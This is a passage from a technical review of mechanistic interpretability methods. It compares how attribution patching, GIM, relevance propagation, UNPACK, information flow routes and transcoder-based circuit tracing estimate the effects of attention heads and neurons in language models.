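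On IOI, the correction works well in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, applying it in a single step more than doubles the error, because the patch is so large that the quadratic term overshoots. With five steps, the error is only about four percentage points lower than that of attribution patching.

Factual recall is much harder to estimate. The error on Llama-3.1-8B is still 48.7% after five steps, so the estimates are far too inaccurate to use as measurements. In these prompts, Zhang and Wang replaced one early token with a random one, which may disturb the model more than swapping two names.

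Some of the remaining error may have a source other than curvature. Integrated gradients for a single head should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but on IOI in Pythia-410M its error was 17.3% with 10 steps and about 18.5% with 35. This suggests that the estimate and the reference differ in some other way, such as in how the experiment computed them.

Correction can still change which heads a researcher looks at. In GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 has the seventh-largest true effect on the IOI task, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, low enough to be left out of most circuits. One correction step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, with a reliability score of 1.32, well above the cut-off. Zhang and Wang call this head a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues list it as one of the circuit's two previous-token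 heads.

Such changes matter mostly near the boundary of a circuit. On the same task, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings of all 144 heads was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after. Even without the correction, attribution patching placed 19 of the 20 heads with the largest true effects in its top 20. The gain was larger on the greater-than task, where five-step correction raised the average overlap between the estimated and true top five from 70% to 83%.

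The argument for the correction depends on how long it takes to run, and a later study weakens that argument. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed several methods on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B. On IOI, correcting 256 neurons in a layer took 19 seconds with one step and 169 seconds with five. Patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer exactly took 125 seconds. Exact patching needs no gradients, and the model can process many patches in one batch.

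Zhang and Wang's appendix describes a cheaper route, which computes Hδ once for all components together and then reads off each component's part. But the part belonging to component i is

δ_i · Σ_j H_ij δ_j

This sum includes the interactions between component i and every other component, so it no longer corrects the estimate of patching i alone.

### GIM and attention that compensates for itself

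Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) addresses a different problem, which Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. Suppose a head gives three tokens attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If we remove either of the first two attention scores, the softmax moves its weight to the other token, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The output changes only if we remove both scores.

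The gradient behaves in the same way. If s_j is the attention weight on token j and g_j is the slope of the output with respect to that weight, the gradient for the attention score a_j is

∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

When all the tokens with substantial weight have the same g, the differences are zero and the gradient nearly vanishes. Edin and colleagues found this in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset.

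Attention self-repair differs from the saturation that AtP* corrects. In saturation, patching one query or key has a large effect that the gradient underestimates. In attention self-repair, patching one score has a small effect, and the gradient correctly reflects this. GIM tries to estimate what would happen if several scores changed together, and Edin and colleagues acknowledge that whether one wants this estimate depends on the causal question.

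GIM leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It recomputes the softmax with all scores divided by 2. This flattens the attention weights, so more tokens with different values count and the gradient no longer vanishes.
- It treats the normalization divisor as a constant.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input, such as a query and a key.

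The halving corrects a double count. If an input of 3 gives a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. The gradient with respect to the input is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, so the estimated drop from removing the input is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true drop. Halving is right here, but if a head affected only the key, GIM would halve an estimate that was already correct. Edin and colleagues call the correction an oversimplification.

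Freezing the divisor is also a choice about what to estimate. Kramár and colleagues worked out a simple case, a model consisting only of a normalization. Freezing made the estimate more accurate when the patch turned the vector by more than 60 degrees without changing its length much. It usually made the estimate less accurate when the patch was small compared with the whole stream, as it is for most single heads. Edin and colleagues freeze the divisor for a different reason. They want to leave out the rescaling that makes a removed head seem less important.

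The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from each method's scores and measures how much of the model's performance each circuit recovers. GIM averaged 2.13 over eleven combinations of model and task, compared with 1.56 for the better version of EAP-IG and 0.93 for edge attribution patching. For Llama-3.1-8B on the IOI task, the figures were 2.54, 2.08 and 0.85 respectively.

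A score above 1 means the circuits did better on average than the full model, which is possible if they leave out components that oppose the right answer. A method therefore scores higher on this measure if it can tell helpful connections from harmful ones. GIM scored about the same as EAP-IG on the benchmark's other measure, which ignores the sign of the attribution scores and penalizes any departure from the full model's behaviour.

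The change to the softmax, which deals with attention self-repair, may contribute the least. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn on the simpler task of finding the input words that matter most to an answer, then measured the damage from deleting those words. For Llama-3.2-1B on yes-or-no questions, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.36 without the frozen divisor and to 0.45 without the halving, but only to 0.68 without the softmax change. The differences varied across other models and datasets, and the test doesn't measure heads directly.

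In Zhang and Wang's main comparison, which covers only the five most important heads, GIM did worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of single heads in all but one of the thirteen settings. Zhang and Wang attribute this to GIM's different aim, the faithfulness of connections. But in a separate test with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error over attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, so it isn't always worse.

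The order is reversed on the benchmark that GIM was built for. Zhang and Wang report results for their five-step correction in six settings but leave GIM out. Edin and colleagues' figures for GIM are higher in five of those settings, such as 3.54 against 2.15 for Gemma-2-2B on IOI, and equal in the sixth. Researchers therefore have reason to choose GIM when they want a circuit that performs well, but to avoid it when they want to know what a single head does.

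### Where the error arises

AtP* and GIM both treat the attention softmax as a main source of misleading gradients. Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mostly from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and that both earlier methods correct only local effects.

Their evidence comes from feed-forward neurons. The curvature of the whole model's output with respect to a neuron's input z was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, f″(z), and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). When they used f″(z) to correct the estimates, the error exceeded 750%.

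But this comparison doesn't isolate the local part. By the chain rule,

d²M/dz² = M′ f″(z) + M″ f′(z)²

where M′ and M″ are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the neuron's activation. The first term is the local curvature multiplied by how strongly the output depends on the neuron, and the second is the curvature of the later network. Zhang and Wang compared the left side with f″(z) alone. Without the factor M′, the two could disagree widely even if the activation function caused all of the error.

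Another of their results suggests the opposite. Exact patching has the same effect whether we replace a neuron's value before or after its activation function, so the two gradient estimates differ only in whether the gradient passes through that function. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when patching before the function and 4.3% when patching after it, compared with 35.4% and 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B. For neurons, most of the error seems to arise at the activation function, and we can avoid it by patching after the function, as Kramár and colleagues did.

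Attention heads are different because only a matrix multiplication lies between a head's output and the residual stream. This step has no nonlinearity, so the whole error must come from later components, as Zhang and Wang say. Baroni and colleagues found that removing normalization did not make attribution patching more accurate, which suggests that the error comes from later attention and feed-forward layers.

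A later component can still be a softmax. Head 11 of layer 4 is a previous-token head, which influences the answer mainly by changing the keys that induction heads use. Its underestimated effect therefore passes through the softmax of a later head, which could easily saturate. AtP*'s softmax fix would not help, because it recomputes only the softmax directly after a patched query or key. GradDrop does deal with later layers, and GIM changes every softmax on the backward pass, so neither method is purely local.

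Zhang and Wang's direct comparison with AtP* is inconclusive because they tested their own version of it. They describe that version as suppressing gradients where a component's activation moves into a different region, whereas the original blocks gradients one layer at a time. A better test for heads would hold the later attention patterns fixed in both the exact patch and the estimate. If the error nearly disappeared, the later softmaxes would be responsible; if it stayed, the feed-forward layers would be the likelier source. Relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with other rules for passing credit backwards, also depends on which nonlinear steps cause the error.

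### Correcting estimates from a few exact measurements

The errors may be regular enough to predict, whatever their cause. Guided-AP, a method from Zhang and colleagues, patches a small number of components exactly, compares the results with the gradient estimates, and uses the differences to correct the estimates for the components it hasn't patched.

On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign. The method sorts the components in a layer into eight groups by the size of their estimates and takes an equal random sample from each. It then adds the median error of the sample, c, to every estimate that it hasn't checked:

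estimate for component i = Δ_i if measured, and Δ̂_i + c otherwise

In the main tests, the method used a sample of 64 neurons and another 192 exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. Compared with patching only the neurons with the largest estimates for the same computing time, the method lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual recall and 20% on subject-verb agreement. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

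The sample of neurons has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction raised the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on IOI in Gemma-2-9B.

The estimates were already good before these improvements. In a smaller test on the same model, the errors of plain attribution patching on IOI added up to 1.47% of the total size of the true effects. Checking the largest estimates lowered this to 1.29%, and Guided-AP to 0.95%. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction mostly improved the estimates for less important ones.

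Part of the shared error may come from rounding. Every exact effect is measured against the same unpatched run, so a small numerical error in that run would shift all the effects equally. When Zhang and colleagues computed the final outputs in higher precision, the gains on Gemma-2-9B fell to between 10% and 23%.

For attention heads, they tested a version that uses errors measured on earlier prompts. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, calculated the average error for each measured head, and used it to correct that head's average estimated effect on 100 new prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, although the measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. Evidently, a few heads account for most of the error, and their estimates are off in the same direction across prompts.

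The same procedure raised the error by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. The procedure measured heads mainly on prompts where their estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. It brought no clear gain on subject-verb agreement.

Learning the corrections also takes computing time, so it is worthwhile only in long analyses. Where the corrections helped, Zhang and colleagues estimate that they would make up for the time spent learning them after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, spending the same computing time on exact patches of the heads with the largest estimates gave a lower error in every setting.

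## Holding the nonlinear parts fixed to trace contributions

Attribution patching replaces every nonlinear step with its slope. A related group of methods extends the idea behind path expansion, which treats recorded attention patterns as constants. These methods run the model once on a prompt and record every attention weight, every normalization divisor and the factor by which each neuron scaled its input. With these numbers held fixed, the rest of the model is addition and matrix multiplication, so the logit again splits exactly into contributions, even in a model with feed-forward layers.

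### A frozen copy of the model

For each nonlinear step, the table gives the number to take from the run and the linear step that remains.

| Step | Number taken from the run | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | attention weights A_ij | W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j |
| Normalization | divisor S | x/S |
| ReLU or GELU neuron with input s | factor g = output/s | g s |
| Gated neuron with input s | gate value g | g s |

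A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so a component's contribution in the frozen copy is its output multiplied by the copy's gradient with respect to that output. One backward pass gives the contributions of every component. Each includes the component's effect through later components, so the totals overlap, as they did for virtual attention heads.

These contributions are exact for the frozen copy, but the model's own factors would change if a head were removed. Suppose head A adds 2 to the input of a GELU neuron and head B subtracts 1.5. The input is 0.5, the factor is 0.69 and the output is 0.35. In the frozen copy, A's credit is 1.38 and B's is −1.04, which add up to the output apart from rounding. But removing A from the model lowers the output by only 0.45, about a third of A's credit, because the factor drops to 0.07. Removing B raises the output by 1.61 instead of the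 1.04 that its credit implies.

Freezing attention loses more, since a previous-token head again gets no credit for changing where an induction head attends.

Freezing the normalization divisor is the natural way to divide a logit among components, because their contributions then add up to the logit, apart from constants. If we instead multiply each component's output by the true gradient, the results add up to zero, whatever the logit is. This happens because doubling the whole residual stream leaves the normalized vector unchanged, so the slope along the stream's own direction is zero. The true gradient is still the better estimate of what happens when we remove a head whose output is small.

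### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which researchers developed for image classifiers in 2015, starts from the output and passes its value backwards. At a linear layer, an input that supplied 30% of a sum receives 30% of the sum's relevance:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i W_ij / Σ_k x_k W_kj) R_j

In a conservative attribution method, total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, found that multiplying inputs by gradients breaks this property in attention heads and LayerNorm. They restored it by treating the attention weights and the LayerNorm scale as constants. Because the attention weights are held constant, no relevance reaches the queries.

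Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, brought these rules into attribution patching. Relevance patching (RelP) multiplies the change in a component's activation between two prompts by a coefficient from LRP instead of an ordinary gradient:

estimate = (activation on matched prompt − activation on original prompt) · ρ

It takes the same three passes as attribution patching. To compute ρ, Jafari and colleagues froze the normalization divisors and the GELU or SiLU factors. In Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which have gated feed-forward layers, they also halved the gradient where the gate multiplies its input, as GIM does.

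They tested the estimates on 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names swapped. The table gives the correlation with exact activation patching for five of the eight models.

| Model | Attention outputs: attribution patching | Attention outputs: RelP | Feed-forward outputs: attribution patching | Feed-forward outputs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
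| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP improves greatly on ordinary gradients for feed-forward outputs. In GPT-2 small, much of the problem with ordinary gradients lies in the first feed-forward layer, which acts as an extension of the embedding. RelP also did better on the residual stream in all eight models. A patch to the residual stream replaces the whole vector, and Kramár and colleagues found that freezing the divisor helps with large changes of this kind.

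The evidence for attention heads is weaker. Attribution patching already did well on attention outputs in most of the models, and in GPT-2 small it did slightly better than RelP. In the largest model, Qwen2-7B, RelP's correlation was only 0.569. The scores also describe attention outputs as a whole rather than single heads, and a high correlation doesn't mean the estimates are the right size. Jafari and colleagues didn't freeze the attention patterns in these tests, although their list of rules includes that option. The results therefore support freezing the normalization and the neurons, but they don't show how freezing attention patterns would affect the estimates.

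One also has to choose which of the two runs supplies the frozen values. Jafari and colleagues use the original prompt, whereas *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the corrupted one, to match an experiment that restores clean activations. This choice can greatly change the estimated effect. If the corrupted prompt removes head A from the GELU neuron above, A's true effect is 0.45, but the estimate is 1.38 with the original run's factor and 0.13 with the corrupted run's.

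### Passing relevance through the attention pattern

AttnLRP, a later variant, is designed to include the attention weights. A head's output is a product of weights and values, and AttnLRP assigns half the relevance to each. It then passes the weights' half back through a linear approximation of the softmax and splits it equally between queries and keys.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the halving rule's results depend on how the calculation is written. For example, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 can be computed in two ways. If we multiply 2 by 3 first, the rule works backwards from 24 and assigns 12 to the 4 and 6 each to the 2 and the 3. If we multiply 3 by 4 first, it assigns 12 to the 2 and 6 each to the 3 and the 4. Both orders compute the same function, and in both, setting any one of the three numbers to zero removes the whole 24.

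In BERT, an older model, You and colleagues also compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, Ali and colleagues' rule. They had trained the model to classify the sentiment of reviews, and they checked how well each rule predicted the effect of removing one input word at a time. CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constant and so ignores how the attention pattern came about, did better. Treating the weights this way helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in early ones.

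You et al. suggest two reasons why passing relevance through the softmax causes errors. A head with no preference still spreads its attention evenly, and AttnLRP treats this default as evidence about the input. The linear approximation of the softmax can also miss the large effect of removing a whole word, much as attribution patching does. Both findings concern input words, so they are only indirect evidence about how much credit heads should get.

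### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, work backwards from the final vector without using gradients or a target token. At each point they have a sum of vectors, y = z_1 + … + z_m, and score each term by how close it is to the sum:

proximity(z_j, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z_j − y‖₁, 0)

The double bars with a subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Each term's share is its proximity divided by the total proximity. The method keeps the terms whose share exceeds a threshold, then repeats the process on the vectors they came from. It treats attention weights as constants and uses a linearized LayerNorm.

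This rule never gives negative credit. If y = (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2) and (1, −1), the first vector has proximity 2 and the second has proximity 0, although the second supplied a third of the larger entry. A component that writes the negative of the sum always scores 0, so the routes can't show erasure or a head that opposes the answer.

The method also treats each feed-forward layer as a single unit. It traces both the layer's output and the residual stream that bypasses the layer back to the same vector, then ranks heads by their share of that vector. It does not rank a head higher for supplying the particular directions that the feed-forward layer used.

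On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted mostly of heads from the known circuit and several heads that were active on nearly every prompt. Those general heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. The method took 5 seconds for 50 examples, against a reported 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search based on patching.

On the greater-than task, the same heads were active whether the start year ended in 01 or in a later number, but they became less important when it ended in 00. Ferrando and Voita see this as a sign that patching is fragile, because Hanna and colleagues had used 01 for their corrupted prompts, and a model continuing from 01 still has to compare years. But the patching and route results are compatible, because patching detects that a head writes something different when the year changes from 32 to 01, while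 the routes show only that it writes a substantial amount in both cases.

### UNPACK

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) start by writing both attention heads and feed-forward layers as φ(S)U, where the scores S determine how strongly to select each of the values U. In a head, φ is the softmax, and there is one value vector for each earlier position. In a feed-forward layer, φ is the activation function, the scores are the neurons' inputs, and the values are the neurons' output weights.

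Their method, UNPACK, passes credit backwards in four steps:

1. Give each component a credit equal to its direct contribution to the target logit, with the final divisor frozen.
2. Divide a component's credit I among its entries, which are positions for a head and neurons for a feed-forward layer, using I_i = I φ(S)_i (U_i · d) / Σ_k φ(S)_k (U_k · d). The direction d is the target token's unembedding vector at first. Further back, it is the vector that the layer itself wrote.
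3. Divide each entry's credit among the earlier components that built it.
4. Repeat until all the credit has reached the embeddings.

For a neuron, the third step divides credit among earlier components in proportion to what each added to the neuron's input. This gives the same shares as freezing the neuron's factor. For a head, the step splits credit into three equal parts, which correspond to K-, Q- and V-composition. The key part goes to the components that built the key, in proportion to their share of the attention score. The query part goes to those that built the query, and the value part goes to those that built the value.

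UNPACK can therefore give a previous-token head credit for its effect on an induction head, which a copy of the model with fixed attention patterns can't do. But the split into equal thirds is a convention that doesn't follow from the model's computation, and so is the choice of d. This choice gives an entry more credit for aligning with its own layer's output, even if the next component reads a different direction.

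The division in the second and third steps becomes unstable when contributions cancel. If two components contribute 10 and −9, their sum is 1, so they would receive 10 and −9 times the credit being divided. UNPACK prevents this by keeping the denominator at or above 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, here 0.8 × 19 = 15.2. The shares become 0.66 and −0.59, and about 93% of the credit is lost at that step. UNPACK's ranking of input words was no better than chance on 15 prompts without a limit, but it passed on all 15 with limits between 0.2 and 1.5 times the sum of the absolute values.

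### How UNPACK compares with experiments

UNPACK's interaction scores measure how strongly a component affects the selection scores of later ones. For a later head, the score is the spread of the component's contributions across positions, because adding the same amount to every attention score doesn't change the head's attention. For a later feed-forward layer, it is the size of the component's contribution to the neurons' inputs. Chen and colleagues added up each component's scores. They also removed the component's output from the input to all later heads or all later feed-forward layers, and compared the total score with the resulting rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

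In five Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation within a layer was between 0.72 and 0.86 for influence on heads and between 0.86 and 0.96 for influence on feed-forward layers. This is good agreement, but the test was fairly easy because it used only about five components from each layer, chosen to cover the range of scores, and components that differ widely are easier to rank. The scores are computed before any credit is divided, so the correlations don't test the thirds or the denominators. The scores also measure a component's influence on general text rather than its share in one output.

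The IOI circuit can be used to test the credit assignments. On 100 prompts, Chen and colleagues started the backward walk at heads whose inputs Wang and colleagues had already traced, and ranked the earlier heads by the credit they received. The table omits heads in layer 0, the first layer.

| Known connection in GPT-2 small | Branch | Median rank of the best sender | Share of walks that found one |
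|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition to name movers | query | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate-token to S-inhibition | value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction to S-inhibition | value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token to induction | key | 3 | 98% |

The connections also appeared in the right branches. In the name movers' key branch, the S-inhibition heads ranked only tenth and appeared in 48% of the walks. UNPACK recovered these connections without a matched prompt, although the researchers knew where to start and which branch to check.

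On the greater-than task, the best component in each group that Hanna and colleagues had identified also ranked near the top, but not every member did. Of the six heads that supply feed-forward layer 8, the best ranked second among 60 components and the worst 31st.

Credit and causal effect differ most clearly in layer 0. Head 8 of layer 0 received 13.3% of the credit flowing into the name movers on IOI prompts, and 13.6% on control sentences where no name repeats. The strongest S-inhibition head received 1.5% on IOI prompts and 0.6% on the controls. Chen and colleagues suggest that layer-0 components act like a constant bias, contributing to every prompt whether or not the model is doing the task. The attention rule may also add to layer 0's credit, because it credits a component for raising the score of the attended position even if the component raises every other position's score equally,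 which would leave the attention pattern unchanged.

Comparing prompts with controls helps separate these general contributions from the specific ones. For example, the credit that head 0 of layer 3, a duplicate-token head, sent to the S-inhibition heads fell from 4.4% on the prompts to 0.2% on the controls. But the circuit's other two duplicate-token heads, both in layer 0, appeared in every walk on both kinds of sentence, and the credit of one of them rose on the controls. The comparison would therefore misclassify two known members of the circuit as bias. It also requires a suitable control, which removes part of the advantage over patching. Chen and colleagues had no such control for the greater-than task.

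Chen and colleagues also ran four of these methods on 300 sentences in GPT-2 small. They deleted input words once from most to least relevant and once from least to most relevant, then measured the area between the two curves for the probability of the predicted word. A larger area is better.

| Method | Where credit goes at an attention head | Area |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | a third each to queries, keys and values | 0.085 |
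| Information flow routes | values only, never negative | 0.084 |
| AttnLRP | half to the attention weights, half to the values | 0.066 |
| CP-LRP | values only | 0.049 |
| Random order | | −0.001 |

AttnLRP does better than CP-LRP here, the reverse of You and colleagues' result, so which rule does better can depend on whether words are deleted one at a time or cumulatively. Information flow routes did about as well as UNPACK, even though their scores don't depend on the predicted word. A method may therefore do well on this test mostly by finding words that matter to the model in general, which would make the test a weak basis for choosing between rules for heads.

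### Contributions that cancel

UNPACK has to limit its denominators whenever opposing contributions make up more than a tenth of the absolute total. Measurements in *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) suggest that this is common. Holding the final divisor fixed, Oskin calculated the direct contributions of individual neurons and of each dimension of each head's output to the logit. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour.

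With cancellation on this scale, the number of components responsible for a single prediction depends on how contributions are measured. It is between 3,000 and 200,000 when they are measured against the absolute total, but only dozens when they are measured against the net. In the main model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small, 53 components account for 90% of a prediction by the net measure.

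The smaller figure can mislead because it is a share of the net contribution. If supporting contributions total 8 and opposing ones total −7, the net is 1. A few components that add 0.9 then account for "90% of the prediction" but only about a ninth of the support. Oskin argues that the opposing contributions mostly reflect maintenance of the residual stream rather than support for a competing answer.

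An experiment gives some support to the smaller count. With all but eight neurons and head outputs at the final position set to zero, the main model still predicted the same token. Keeping eight random components instead never preserved the prediction in 115 cases. In twelve models from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters, between 2 and 16 components were enough. However, the full model still ran at the earlier positions, so these sets leave out everything that prepared the information there. Matching the top token is also a weaker requirement than reproducing the logits, especially because the final normalization scales up whatever remains.

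### Circuit tracing with transcoders

A frozen neuron factor doesn't show why the neuron was active, and a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Transcoders address both problems by replacing feed-forward layers with more interpretable versions, in which only a few features are active at once. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used transcoders and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features. This made the computation graph of GPT-2 small linear except for the attention patterns.

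Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the idea at Anthropic for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

Here x^ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ contains the features' activations, and ŷ^ℓ approximates the feed-forward layer's output. JumpReLU sets inputs below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. One feature can replace a chain of neurons that repeat the same signal from layer to layer, which shortens the graphs.

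When the transcoder replaced the feed-forward layers, the 18-layer model's top token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy tokens, which the model had predicted with more than 80% confidence. For a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore freeze the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their values from the original run, and add an error term to each feed-forward output to correct for the difference between the transcoder and the real layer. The adjusted model then reproduces the original output exactly.

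The features' inputs are now linear in the activations of earlier features. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where w_{s→t} adds up all the routes from s to t through attention heads and the residual stream. The edges into a feature, including those from tokens and error terms, add up to its input. A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. Their default setting removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour.

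The error terms guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the graph is right. Nothing feeds into an error term, so whatever a head contributed through one can't be traced back. In one example graph, only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, and only 37% when each layer had a separate transcoder. When a request to write malware was given in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the graph couldn't explain the refusal.

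Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graph predicts the effects of interventions. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature and measured the change in later features. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. They then disturbed the original and the adjusted model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The agreement got much worse over further layers, particularly in the size of the change, and the researchers suspect the frozen divisors are the cause.

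The attention patterns were held fixed in both models during this comparison, so it doesn't measure the error from freezing attention. That error can hide the step that explains the output. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the model attended to that word. The first "Aunt", which matches the final "Aunt", has no visible role in this step.

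The graphs don't attribute anything to individual heads either, because an edge combines all of them into one number.

### Attributing attention scores to features and heads

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added both missing parts. To explain where a head attends, they write the streams at the query and key positions as sums of features and multiply out the attention score:

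score = (Σ_m a_m f_m + b + e)ᵀ W_QK (Σ_n a′_n f_n + b + e′)

The first bracket describes the query position and the second the key position. Each f is a feature's direction, a and a′ are activations, b is a constant, and e and e′ are the parts not captured by the features. Each term in the expansion pairs a component from the query position with one from the key position, and the terms sum exactly to the score. This is the same expansion that gave Q- and K-composition in a two-layer model, with features in place of heads. If the model normalizes the stream first, the expansion again holds the divisor fixed.

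To find out which heads carry an edge, the researchers calculate a *head loading*:

loading of head h = a_s a_t (f_tᵀ W_OV^h f_s) A^h

where A^h is the head's attention weight from the target position to the source position. This works only if the edge crosses a single attention layer, because the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer.

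The drawback is that feed-forward layers are nonlinear again. The new graphs use gradients to attribute features through them, so the explanation may hold only very close to the original input. Transcoders had avoided this problem, but Kamath and colleagues chose autoencoders on the residual stream because the alternatives they tried accumulated more error from layer to layer.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the method showed that the heads carrying "Sally" forward attend partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had earlier copied the information that "Aunt" came before "Sally". When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of the selected heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

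They had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, probably because freezing prevents later heads from compensating when the first ones stop attending. A head loading therefore measures a head's contribution to an edge in the original run, but can't be used to predict what happens when that head changes.

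Head loadings can also show differences that the features alone do not. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, information flows from "banana" to the colour word through largely generic features, but different heads carry it. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and the other does so when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

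The expansion explains attention scores, not attention weights. A head may attend to "Sally" because the score for "Sally" is high or because the scores for all other words are low. The method gives the terms for every position, but researchers still have to look by hand for the other positions that matter. The number of terms also grows with the product of the numbers of features active at the two positions. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for a more compact description by splitting the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts. A high score then means a query and a key align within one of these parts.

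The computing power required also limits who can use these methods. UNPACK and information flow routes need only one forward pass and no training. But Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on an H100, a high-end AI chip, takes about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter one. In May 2025, Anthropic released an open-source library for tracing circuits in open-weight models.

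## Claims about particular heads in large models, and how well they stand up

Much of the evidence so far comes from GPT-2 small or from short, artificial sentences. But some of the best-known claims about attention heads concern larger models and broader abilities, such as learning a task from examples in the prompt or finding a fact in a long document. These claims usually start from a simple score that picks out a group of heads, so what the score leaves out matters a great deal.

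### Induction heads and in-context learning

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they can use what came before. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) call this in-context learning and measure it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They argue that induction heads, which continue sequences that occurred earlier in the text, may account for most in-context learning in models of any size.

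In a two-layer attention-only model, one can recognize an induction head from its weights. Feed-forward layers make this much harder, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one and raise that token's logit.

They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Every standard model with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training. The difference in loss grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms), and induction heads formed at the same time. A one-layer model can't form them because the mechanism needs two heads in different layers. To test whether this was the obstacle, the researchers let each head mix the key at a position with the key before it:

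new key at j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

where σ(α) is a learned number between 0 and 1. A single head can then match the preceding token by itself, and one-layer models with this change did show the sudden improvement.

The strongest evidence comes from removing heads. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. Removal is a sound test there because, with the attention patterns fixed, path expansion is nearly exact. With feed-forward layers, Olsson and colleagues warn, removing a head that does nothing useful may still push a neuron out of its working range. A neuron may also work with either of two heads, like the OR neuron. They had no ablations at all for the full-scale models, where the cost would have been high. Their own assessment of the evidence weakens accordingly:

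| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
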